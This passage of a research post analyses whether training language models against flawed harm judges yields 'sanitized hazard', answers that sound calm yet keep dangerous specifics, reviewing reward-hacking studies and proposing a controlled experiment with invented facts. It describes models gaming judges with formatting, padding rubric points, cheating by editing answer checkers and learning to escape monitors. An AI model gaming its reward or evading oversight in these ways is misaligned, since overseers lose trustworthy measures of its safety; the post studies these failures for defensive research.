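The model trained with the guard-only reward refused nearly everything, as happened in Kim and colleagues' runs on harmful prompts alone. The model trained with the joint reward rarely refused, and both outside judges still found it much safer than before. The most natural explanation is that it learned to give safe alternatives and general information. But the figures would be the same if it gave dangerous instructions in neutral language and both judges missed them, and the evaluation didn't count specific details or compare wording.

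After the model was trained with the joint reward, WildGuard seems to have passed a larger share of the answers that Qwen3-235B rejected. Before training, Qwen3-235B rated 52.5% of the answers unsafe and WildGuard rated 35.3% unsafe, so WildGuard must have passed at least 33% of the answers that Qwen3-235B rejected. After training, the rates were 13.5% for Qwen3-235B and 1.9% for WildGuard, which raises that minimum to 86%. The same pattern appeared with reasoning switched on. It resembles the quillstone example, where the unchanged judge caught a much smaller share of full answers after training.

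Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-235B applies a stricter safety standard, in which case training would remove the answers that all the judges rate unsafe and leave the disputed ones. Neutral wording also doesn't seem to make WildGuard miss harm often, since a news tone made no difference to its ratings in Eiras and colleagues' test. The judges disagreed on at least 200 or so answers after training. Checking those answers for dangerous detail would provide better evidence about sanitized hazard than any of the published scores.

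Two experiments from 2026 bear on parts of the argument. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, such as fulfilling requests and avoiding harmful assistance, and used a weighted sum of 89 of them as the reward. For each prompt, they picked the candidate answer with the highest reward, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. This method optimizes less strongly than reinforcement learning because it chooses from a fixed set of candidates instead of repeatedly sampling new ones from the model as it changes.

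Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made answers both more helpful and more harmful in all three trained models, which had between 12 and 20 billion parameters. This is good evidence that rewarding helpfulness can preserve or add harmful content, even when the reward is drawn from a constitution. But measured harm rose here, whereas in sanitized hazard the training judge's harm score would fall while the dangerous details stayed.

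In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Their safety task set rewards by simple rules about format and keywords, without a harm judge. A large separate model that played no part in the safety training evaluated the results. Under a reward that strongly favored refusing, it classified 42.6% of the smallest model's answers and 18.3% of the largest model's as reward hacking. Adding a reward for matching a reference answer reduced these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%.

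Yao and colleagues describe refusals of harmless questions, stock templates and invented visual evidence, but have no category for dangerous detail in neutral language, which is unsurprising given what their rules rewarded. They also compared the trained model with the model before reinforcement learning. In several settings, reward hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers, so training was creating failures as well as keeping ones the model already had. A similar comparison could find sanitized hazards by selecting answers whose harm score had improved and counting the dangerous details before and after training.

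### The studies compared with the criteria

The table also includes two methods that reward safety without rewarding concealment, Kim and colleagues' TARS and Yuan and colleagues' safe-completion training.

| Study | Trained against a harm judge? | Specifics measured independently? | Wording softened while specifics stayed? | No reward for concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, filtering | Partly; the judge mostly filtered data | No; the filtering model also scored most behaviors | No; lying gave way to steering | Partly; nothing paid for fooling the filter, but ratings favored hiding the error from users |
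| Wen and colleagues, penalty alone | Yes | Partly; people labelled toxicity | No; toxicity fell | No; the starting model had already learned to hide toxicity |
| Wen and colleagues, penalty and added reward | Yes | Partly; people labelled toxicity | Partly; toxicity stayed and classifiers missed more of it | No; the reward paid for hidden toxicity |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, joint reward | Yes | No; two outside judges scored overall safety | Not measured | Yes |
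| Gaebler and colleagues | Partly; harm was one part of a rubric used to select answers | No; the results concern overall harmfulness | No; measured harm rose | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues, safety task | No; the reward used format and keyword rules | No; a separate model judged overall quality | No; the failures were of other kinds | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues, TARS | Yes | No; a separate classifier scored harm | Not measured | Yes |
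| Yuan and colleagues, safe-completion | Yes | Partly; people rated overall safety | Not measured | Yes |

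## How much can be inferred from reward hacking in other tasks?

Without direct observations, the case for sanitized hazard rests on reasoning about how training works and on analogy with other tasks. Researchers have trained language models against automatic judges of medical advice, factual answers, mathematics and code, and some of those models raised their scores without getting better at the task. In Williams and colleagues' filtering experiment, a chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which is close to what sanitized hazard predicts, but most cases involve no harmful content. The cases would have to support both the claim that training against a judge that relies on surface cues softens the wording and the claim that the hazardous details remain.

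### Headings that passed for correct answers

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes one of the clearest cases, which was discovered by accident. The study included 16 training runs that combined four language models with four mixtures of rewards. One mixture used only HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one, and the model earned a reward of 1 if its answer was marked correct and 0 otherwise.

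With this reward, the small model Qwen3-4B changed little for about 400 steps. Its judged accuracy then rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA, and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Su had kept out of training. None of the other 15 runs showed this pattern.

Su then searched the model's answers to 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training for the correct answer or its main words. Only 10 (6.7%) contained the correct answer. GPT-4o marked 47 (31.3%) as correct, and 40 of those lacked the correct answer. Five repeat gradings gave between 32% and 34%, so random variation in the judge didn't produce this rate. The post doesn't explain why the rate is far below the 95% in the training curve.

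The model had learned a particular layout for its answers. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. To test whether the layout mattered, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The reformatting may have introduced a few correct answers, which would exaggerate the effect, but similar gains appeared for several other models.

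Su argues that reformatting did little for the hacked model because the model had already learned the style that GPT-4o favored. The results only partly support this. Reformatting lowered the hacked model's score on HotpotQA by 4 points but raised it on SimpleQA by 10, about as much as it raised the other models' scores. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the hacked model's scores fell slightly on both datasets.

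Su later gave the judge a much shorter prompt and has not seen the problem since. This is encouraging, but the problem was rare to begin with. If each run has a 1 in 16 chance of going wrong, 16 more runs with the old judge would all look normal about 36% of the time.

### Rubrics that pay for mentioning things

Rubric-based reinforcement learning replaces a single grade with a checklist. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. In an ICML paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with three leading models from different companies.

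With the weak judge, many of the gains were false. When it newly credited the model with meeting a medical criterion, all three checkers rejected the credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic.

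Problems remained in the medical run even with the stronger judge. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The design of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent. Training raised the share of "contains something" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and made more claims, including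 more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these correlations don't establish the cause.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the cause more directly. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which doctors wrote to check whether an answer suits the particular user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

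Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed the lower score, so length was not the main problem. The model recovered a third of the loss when the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only for meeting every criterion in a group. An answer could then no longer make up for missing the crucial advice by collecting easy points elsewhere. The fault in the original scoring differs from a judge's reliance on surface cues, because the total can reward the wrong answer even if the judge assesses each criterion correctly.

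### Format, length and agreement

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several sources of reward for training on mathematics, coding, translation and conversation in *RLAR*. When they trained Qwen3-8B with each of three ready-made reward models, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32.0% to zero. The model had begun writing its final answers in the format required by another mathematics set, so the program that looked for answers in GSM8K's format found none. Its score on the other set rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%, depending on the reward model.

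Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. The zero is a misleading measure of mathematical ability, because the model probably still solved many of the problems. It is unclear whether the reward models gave extra reward for the wrong format or simply did not penalize it.

With GPT-5 as the judge, the trained models' average response length rose by 37% for Qwen3-8B and 33% for Llama-3.1-8B. Their GSM8K scores also rose, from 32.0% to 92.0% for Qwen and from 60.5% to 72.0% for Llama, but Llama did worse on the other mathematics set and on one of two coding sets.

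The evidence from sycophancy is also mixed. Beigi and colleagues also tested whether a model would stand by a correct answer when a user disagreed. Ordinary training against a reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6% and its helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2. When an auditing model cut the reward for suspicious answers, sycophancy fell to 36.4% and helpfulness stayed at 78.6. The model could therefore gain nearly as much helpfulness with little increase in sycophancy.

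### Revising for a judge that cannot see the requirements

A judge can also do damage without any training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a language model revise its own answers in response to a judge's comments. They used 1,080 answers from IFEval, a test with requirements that a program can check. The answers had 1,664 requirements between them. One version of the judge was shown only the answer, without the instruction the answer was meant to follow.

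| What the model received before revising | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Comments from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| A request to revise, with no comments | 87% |
| An exact list of the requirements it had failed | 90% |

The starting figure was 84%, so the judge's comments made the answers worse. They led the model to fix 90 failed requirements and break 331 that it had met. For 185 of those 331, the judge had marked correct content as wrong. Its comments didn't cover the other 146, which the model broke while making other edits. In a separate test on a subset of answers, the share of requirements met fell in each of three rounds, from 85.1% at the start to 68.3%.

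The effect was much weaker on other tasks. On factual questions, scores fell 3.7 points after revision with a blind judge's comments and 3.0 points after revision with no comments, which is not a clear difference. On arithmetic, the drop from the judge's comments could be due to chance.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is loose. Here the model tried to act on the judge's written comments, whereas a policy in training receives only a score. The 146 side effects are still relevant, because edits made for one purpose can destroy details that nobody is checking, and a surface-cue judge does not check the specifics in a harmful answer. A model that rewrites the lurid quillstone recipe to sound calmer might accidentally drop the count of forty.

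### What carries over

Reward hacking in other tasks supports fairly well the prediction that a policy will learn softer wording. Su's model found a layout that GPT-4o favored, although nobody had told the model about this preference and GPT-4o had the correct answer for comparison. Qwen3-4B also found most of the flaws that Wang and colleagues planted in a judge. If a harm judge scores neutral wording better, a policy that already samples some neutral answers should be able to find that too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found the same general problem with monitors used as training penalties, since a model can learn to escape detection instead of changing its behavior.

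These cases also show that a rising score from the training judge is poor evidence of success by itself. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the rubric score and the score on doctors' criteria moved in opposite directions on the same medical questions. A harm score could likewise fall while the level of danger stays the same.

It is much harder to say how often this happens. Papers about reward hacking tend to describe runs in which it occurred, and some researchers planted the flaw themselves. One run in 16 is a low rate, but the decline on the doctors' criteria appeared in every repetition of that experiment. The difference may depend on how easily the model can find the flaw and how much reward it gets from exploiting it, so neither figure can be taken as the rate for harm judges.

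### The objection that substance decays

A serious objection to extending the analogy is that, in the most alarming cases of reward hacking, the answers scored higher with the judge but became worse at the task. Sanitized hazard requires answers that remain good enough for someone to use. If training against a harm judge followed the same pattern as training against the medical rubrics, it might produce calm, well-organized answers that would not work for waking quillstone.

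Losing the substance of an answer is the failure in medical advice, but it would be a partial success for a harmful request because the dangerous detail would be lost too. The developer would still have a less helpful model and a misleading score.

There is also evidence that training can favor answers that say very little. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose explanations became shorter and appeared more factual during training. The model was making fewer statements that a judge could fault, but its grasp of the facts had not improved. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, likewise found that rewarding only the proportion of true claims led to much shorter and less detailed answers. Training against a harm judge could have the same effect, since an answer with fewer details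 contains less that the judge could flag.

But the substance does not always get worse. The table compares separate measures of the task before and after training in which some unwanted feature became more common. Each row uses a different measure, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Study | What became more common | Measure of substance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su | Headings and invented context | SimpleQA answers containing the correct one | 8.0% | 6.7% |
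| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Easy points on a rubric | Doctors' criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, instructions | Self-praise | Instruction-following test | 31.7 | 23.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, healthcare | Self-praise | Healthcare test | 42.8 | 36.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, healthcare | Particular words | Healthcare test | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 judge | Longer answers | Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score | 32.0% | 92.0% |
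| Beigi and colleagues, coding | Cheating on visible tests | Llama-3.1-8B's programs passing hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% |

In Su's result, the number of responses containing the correct answer fell from 12 to 10 out of 150, so the model had little substance at the start and kept most of it. The result looks like a collapse only when compared with the judge's inflated score. The coding row should be read with some caution, because Beigi and colleagues also describe a training curve in which true performance fell below its starting level, which is hard to reconcile with the higher score on hidden tests.

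Wang and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to a joint reward, because it added a bonus for a chosen feature to an ordinary quality score. In healthcare, two of the three models that exploited the bonus scored slightly higher than before training, though neither matched the 47.4 scored by a model trained without the bonus. On instructions, all three scored lower than before. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which tested four kinds of flawed training environment, also found that models could learn to exploit a flaw while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved.

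So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that exploiting a judge destroys substance, or that it preserves it. The outcome seems to depend on whether something else in the reward protects the substance, and on how much the substance competes with the feature the judge favors.

### Could a helpfulness reward protect the specifics?

The natural reply to the objection is that a joint reward rewards the policy for keeping the details. The task is also easier than those in most of the cases above. Su's model would have had to learn obscure facts to earn its score without reward hacking. A policy that writes the lurid recipe already produces the details (the felt, the count and the taps) and only has to keep them while changing the surrounding words.

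Chen and colleagues show that a reward can preserve true detail under strong optimization. They scored each answer as

reward = F / (T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × W

where T is the number of factual claims, F is the number that a search of the web supported, and W is 1 if a language model preferred the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set how much detail and overall quality count.

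The first part alone favors short answers. An answer with ten claims, all true, scores 10/11, or 0.91, while one with 50 claims, 30 of them true, scores 30/51, or 0.59. The second part adds to the score for each additional true claim, though by less each time. If a is above about 0.31, the longer answer scores higher overall, despite its 20 unsupported claims.

Rewarding detail created a new problem. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model called him an immigration attorney, wrote that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was true and detailed but hardly addressed the question. The third part of the reward discouraged such answers. Across six tests, the final model's share of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original's, and its answers had 23% more detail, with no loss of overall helpfulness.

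This is good evidence for the reply, but the reward was based on checking every claim against search results. Many helpfulness scores come from a model that reads the answer and predicts whether people would like it. Detail that only looks useful might be enough to get a high score from such a model.

### Detail that only looks useful

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this weakness before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the rubric reward changed. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by just 0.9, though even a paraphrase with the same meaning changed it by about 1. The reward therefore depended more on whether an answer looked specific than on whether it included the most important advice.

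Other models learned to supply content of this kind. Wong and colleagues rewarded a model for writing biographies with many facts, a high proportion of true ones and good overall quality, and it learned to add facts at the expense of accuracy. Similarly, the model in Su's run wrote invented "Key context" sections, and Yao and colleagues' models made up visual details to collect a bonus for evidence. These additions look like specifics, but they would mislead a reader who relied on them.

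For quillstone, this would mean that the policy sometimes writes a false recipe, such as "Quillstone wakes after a count of sixty on green felt, followed by three taps of a silver spoon." This is as neutral and precise as the plain recipe, but it doesn't work. A helpfulness judge without information on how to wake quillstone would give both the same score, and so would a surface-cue harm judge.

We can calculate the effect by adding the false recipe to the original quillstone example and giving it a starting share of 5%, taken from the lurid recipe's share. The harm weight is still 2 and the KL weight is still 0.25. The last column shows the result if the helpfulness judge can check the facts and lowers the false recipe's helpfulness score from 1 to 0.4.

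| Answer | Starting share | Helpfulness judge can't check facts | Helpfulness judge checks facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurid recipe | 45% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Plain recipe | 5% | 28.7% | 38.9% |
| False recipe | 5% | 28.7% | 3.5% |
| Vague answer | 15% | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| Refusal | 30% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

When the helpfulness judge can't check facts, neutral recipes with real specifics get the same reward as those with false ones, so training leaves the two equally likely. Neutral recipes become much more common, but half of them are useless, and the share of all answers with real specifics falls from 50% to about 30%. When the judge can check facts, nearly all the neutral recipes are real, and the share of answers with real specifics is about 40%. A more accurate helpfulness judge would therefore make this model more dangerous if the harm judge stayed as bad as before.

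This calculation also limits the objection. A helpfulness judge that can't distinguish true details from false ones doesn't push the policy towards false ones, so the balance depends on other influences, mainly the model's existing knowledge and how much it writes. If each detail has an independent 90% chance of being right, a recipe with three details is fully correct about 73% of the time, while one with ten is fully correct only about 35% of the time. Rewarding extra detail could therefore make complete recipes less reliable, although errors in details that don't affect the result would do no harm.

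Results from training against judges in other tasks give good reason to expect neutral wording if the harm judge favors it, but they don't show whether the answers would contain real specifics, false ones or almost none. Anyone counting specifics after training would have to check that each is correct, because a harmless, made-up detail in neutral wording can look just like a sanitized hazard.

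## What experiment would test the prediction?

No published experiment settles the question, but researchers could test it without producing anything dangerous. They would teach a small language model some invented facts, declare some of them restricted, and train the model against judges with known faults. They would then count how many restricted facts a reader could recover from the model's answers.

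### Invented facts and a fixed key

Each topic would be an imaginary craft, such as firing a pottery glaze from a country that doesn't exist. It would have three public facts, such as the glaze's color, and three restricted settings that a potter would need to make the glaze. As with quillstone, a rule in the invented world would forbid sharing the settings with outsiders. The settings should be arbitrary so that they are hard to guess. If each has ten equally plausible values, a guesser would get all three right about once in a thousand tries.

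*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared ways of teaching a model false facts. The most successful method was to fine-tune the model on thousands of model-written documents that treat the fact as true. Models taught this way used the facts in related tasks and usually kept asserting them when challenged. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were more fragile, so the experiment should use a plausible invention, such as an ordinary glaze, rather than an implausible one, such as a mineral that rings bells.

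Without precautions, their method also made the model mention the new fact in reply to unrelated questions, which would inflate the count. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text and starting each invented document with a fixed tag.

Scale is a harder problem, because they usually taught one fact at a time, using 40,000 invented documents, while this experiment would need about 400 topics, half for training and half for testing. The researchers would have to run a pilot to find out how few documents per topic are enough. If that is still too many, they could put a reference page in the prompt instead. This would take much less compute, but the model would copy the settings from the page rather than recall them.

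A fixed key would list the correct settings for every topic. A second language model would read each answer and fill in a form with a blank for each setting, and a program would compare the form with the key. Vague or false settings would earn no credit. The second model would never have seen the invented documents, so it couldn't fill in missing settings from memory. To check that tone doesn't affect its reading, the researchers would give it lurid and plain versions of the same answers and compare how many settings it recovers from each.

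The key applies Yang and colleagues' three criteria for harmful content. A restricted setting stands in for unsafe content, a setting for the right topic counts as relevant, and a correct value counts as useful. Like the word-matching measure in their tests, the key compares each answer with a known one, but its reference answers are harmless.

### Judges, rewards and starting models

The researchers would choose the judges' faults themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with their planted bonuses. The proposed experiment would use three judges:

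- **Surface-cue judge:** most of its score depends on alarming wording, and a little on restricted settings.
- **Content-aware judge:** most of its score depends on restricted settings, and a little on alarming wording.
- **Irrelevant-cue judge:** it penalizes something unrelated to danger, such as naming a day of the week.

The irrelevant cue, naming days of the week, shows what training does to facts and wording when the judge responds to neither. It also shows whether the training is strong enough to remove any cue. If the policy keeps naming days of the week, a lack of sanitized hazards under the other judges would be weak evidence against the prediction. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its agents trained with a learned approval signal showed no reward hacking, but the runs were very short, and the paper warns that an agent that fails at everything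 has no chance to hack.

Each judge would be tested with both a penalty-only reward and a joint reward that also scores helpfulness. If the helpfulness score directly rewarded restricted settings, they would almost certainly stay in the answers. A fairer score would come from a language model that rates how well the answer serves the person asking. This model would have a page of correct facts about the topic but wouldn't know which are restricted.

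The experiment would test two KL penalties, one weak enough to barely restrain the policy and one strong enough to keep it near its starting point.

The researchers would also vary how often the starting model gives a full answer in neutral wording. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did something similar with arithmetic puzzles on which a model could cheat by editing the puzzle or the program that checked its answer. They fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, replacing honest solutions with cheating ones until these made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. Because the total stayed the same, the amount of data couldn't explain the differences. During later reinforcement learning, cheating rose sharply latest in the 5% group. One model ended up cheating about 80% of the time with every mixture. Another leveled off at about 19% with the 5% mixture and at roughly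 50% with the other two.

For the glazes, the 2,000 examples would contain fixed shares of refusals and vague answers. Neutral full answers would make up 0%, 5% or 20%, and lurid full answers would make up the rest. The 0% mixture is important because a policy that had seen neutral full answers might just be copying them. Examples can teach a particular trick. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a model that had seen examples of cheating nearly always rewrote the checking program, while a model that discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number.

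The experiment should also use more than one family of models. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models, and only two learned to cheat without examples of cheating. Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to cheat even with examples.

### Four separate measurements

At regular intervals during training, the researchers would save the model, ask it about the 200 test topics and record four things:

- **Restricted facts retained:** the share of answers from which the reader recovers all three settings, and the average number recovered.
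- **Alarming wording:** how dangerous the answers sound, both across all answers that aren't refusals and among those that contain the settings.
- **Refusal rate:** the share of answers that decline to help.
- **Judge score:** the harm score from the judge used in training.

They would also count public facts and quiz the model directly on the settings. The quiz would show whether a setting disappeared because the model forgot it or stopped giving it.

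The measure of alarming wording must not depend on the facts an answer contains. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including violent idioms, historical discussion and threatening verbs applied to harmless objects. Answers that follow the same patterns would test the measure well, since they should score high for alarming wording but contain no restricted settings.

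Any language model used for measurement should differ from the training judge, and people should check its ratings. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained models on one language model's ratings and evaluated them with another. Three people then rated 150 answers without knowing which model wrote them or how the evaluator had scored them. The evaluator's ratings agreed with people's ratings almost as well as those agreed with one another (0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). In two of the three tasks, the evaluator rated answers as less harmful than people did, so it was better at tracking changes in harm than at measuring absolute levels.

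Saving the model throughout training would show the order in which its behavior changes. For example, refusals might rise early and plainly worded recipes only later. Wang and colleagues describe an automatic detector that compared little more than the first and last versions of a model. It detected the reward hacking but dated its start to the final step, more than 500 steps too late.

### What each hypothesis predicts

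The table gives the expected changes under four hypotheses. "Decay" means the answers lose substance in general, as happened in some of the medical training runs.

| Hypothesis | Restricted facts | Public facts | Alarming wording, apart from refusals | Refusals | Judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitized hazard | Mostly stay | Stay | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Refusal | Disappear with the answers | Disappear with the answers | Few answers left to measure | Rise sharply | Falls |
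| Decay | Vanish or become false | Vanish or become false | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Safe answers | Vanish | Stay | Falls | Little change | Falls |

Every hypothesis in the table predicts that judged harm will fall, so the score developers usually watch can't distinguish between them. Questions about public facts, such as a glaze's color, can distinguish decay from safe answers, because a model that has learned to give safe answers can still answer them.

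Sanitized hazard should appear mainly with the surface-cue judge and the joint reward. The next table shows the expected pattern for the quillstone example, calculated from the earlier starting shares and weights. The calculation also assumes that the irrelevant cue is equally common in every kind of answer and easy to drop. Each cell gives the share of answers that contain all the specifics, then the share of those answers that use neutral wording. Before training, these shares are 55% and 9%.

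| Judge | Penalty-only reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-cue | 2.5%; 96% neutral | 42%; 96% neutral |
| Content-aware | 0.1%; 9% neutral | 3.4%; 9% neutral |
| Irrelevant-cue | 55%; 9% neutral | 97%; 9% neutral |

The exact numbers come from invented scores, so the prediction is the overall pattern. Training against the surface-cue judge softens the wording under both rewards, but keeps many of the specifics only under the joint reward. Keeping many specifics is poor evidence on its own, because training against the irrelevant-cue judge keeps the most and leaves the tone unchanged.

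### What result would refute it

The researchers should write down the deciding comparison before training. A natural choice is to compare runs trained with the surface-cue judge to runs trained with the content-aware judge, both with the joint reward, the weak KL penalty and 5% neutral examples. The result would support the prediction if the share of answers that kept all three settings was at least 10 percentage points higher in the surface-cue runs than in the content-aware runs, and if the surface-cue runs' answers also became more neutral than those of runs trained with the irrelevant-cue judge.

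The prediction would fail in this setting if the surface-cue runs lowered judged harm and sampled neutral full answers during training, but ended with about the same retention as the content-aware runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in retention should lie entirely below 10 points. A statistically insignificant difference would not be enough, since a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect. If judged harm never fell, or the policy never sampled a neutral full answer, the experiment would be inconclusive.

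Fixing the threshold in advance makes a disappointing result harder to explain away. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and registered their predictions before the reinforcement learning stage. They predicted, among other things, that the model would get better at following an instruction to think in English. Compliance rose by 9.1 percentage points, which they reported as a real improvement that fell short of their threshold.

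The other combinations of judge, reward, KL penalty and starting mixture would be secondary. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so the analysis would have to correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections across every pair of models, not just the pairs a researcher chooses to report.

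### Why the training run is the unit

Two training runs with the same judge can produce different models, because training involves chance, including the order of the data and which answers the policy samples. If a researcher trained only one model with each judge and collected thousands of answers from both, a highly significant difference would show that the two models differ, but not that the judges caused the difference.

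Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes before they repeated one recipe with only the random seed changed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect they had been interpreting. This control overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Other behavior varied much less, and all three models almost always reasoned in Greek. In the glaze experiment, wording might likewise be stable from run to run while the retained facts vary, or the reverse.

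Safety scores vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing that can independently receive a treatment. Here the treatment is the judge, which a researcher assigns to a whole training run rather than a single answer, so the run is the unit. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows the same rule by treating the saved versions of one run as repeated measurements of that run.

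Treating answers from the same training run as independent can greatly increase the rate of false positives. Suppose that the judge makes no difference, that 35% of answers keep the settings on average, and that the correlation between answers from the same run is 0.05. With one run per judge and 200 answers from each run, such a test would find a significant difference about 55% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 4,000 answers from each run, it would do so about 89% of the time. The rate rises because extra answers measure the chance difference between the two runs more precisely, and the test can't separate that difference from an effect of the judge.

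### How many runs?

Suppose that 40% of answers keep all three settings with the surface-cue judge and 30% with the content-aware judge. The usual formula for the number of independent answers needed with each judge is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356

The 0.35 is the average of the two rates, and 0.65 is 1 minus that average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

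Answers from the same run aren't independent, so the total has to be larger. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for trials that assign treatments to whole groups such as classrooms:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of answers per run, and the ICC (intracluster correlation coefficient) measures how alike answers from the same run are. With 200 answers per run and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. Each judge therefore needs about 3,900 answers (356 × 10.95), or 20 runs of 200.

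Collecting more answers from each run helps only up to a point. The table gives the number of runs needed with each judge.

| Answers per run | ICC 0.01 | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 35 | 52 |
| 200 | 6 | 20 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 19 | 36 |

With an ICC of 0.05, going from 200 to 1,000 answers reduces the total by only one run, and no number of answers would bring it below 18. The smallest figures are too optimistic because the formula works poorly with few runs. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends adding groups or calculating the power by simulation in such cases.

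The ICC of 0.05 is a guess. It means that the true retention rates of different runs have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points for their accuracy score, which would require only five runs with each judge. But they had just three runs, and their 95% interval for the standard deviation stretches from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The ends of that interval would require 3 and about 120 runs with each judge. Their score also measured something other than retained facts, so a pilot should estimate the variation in retained facts before anyone settles on 20 runs.

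Topics create a similar problem. The evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026) has 17,942 rows, but they come from only nine sentences, so it is weak evidence of how a model would handle a tenth sentence. Two hundred answers about ten glazes would have the same weakness, so the design has one answer for each of 200 test topics. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping.

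Using the same topics with every judge partly makes up for this. If some glazes are easy for all the models and others are hard, comparing answers topic by topic cancels out much of that variation. In Miller's example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Comparing by topic doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

The full design has 3 judges, 2 rewards, 2 KL levels and 3 starting mixtures, which makes 36 combinations. Running each one 20 times would take 720 runs. A more realistic plan would use 20 runs for each of four combinations: the surface-cue judge with each of the two rewards, and each of the other two judges with the joint reward. The remaining combinations would get a few runs each, enough to notice large effects.

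Wang and colleagues' training experiments took about 2,000 H100 hours and included at least 14 runs of a model with 4 billion parameters. At that rate, which averages at most about 140 hours per run, 80 runs would take around 11,000 hours. The runs would probably need less computing time with simple judges that look up restricted settings in a key, since Wang and colleagues used judges with 27 billion parameters.

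### A cheap first test without training

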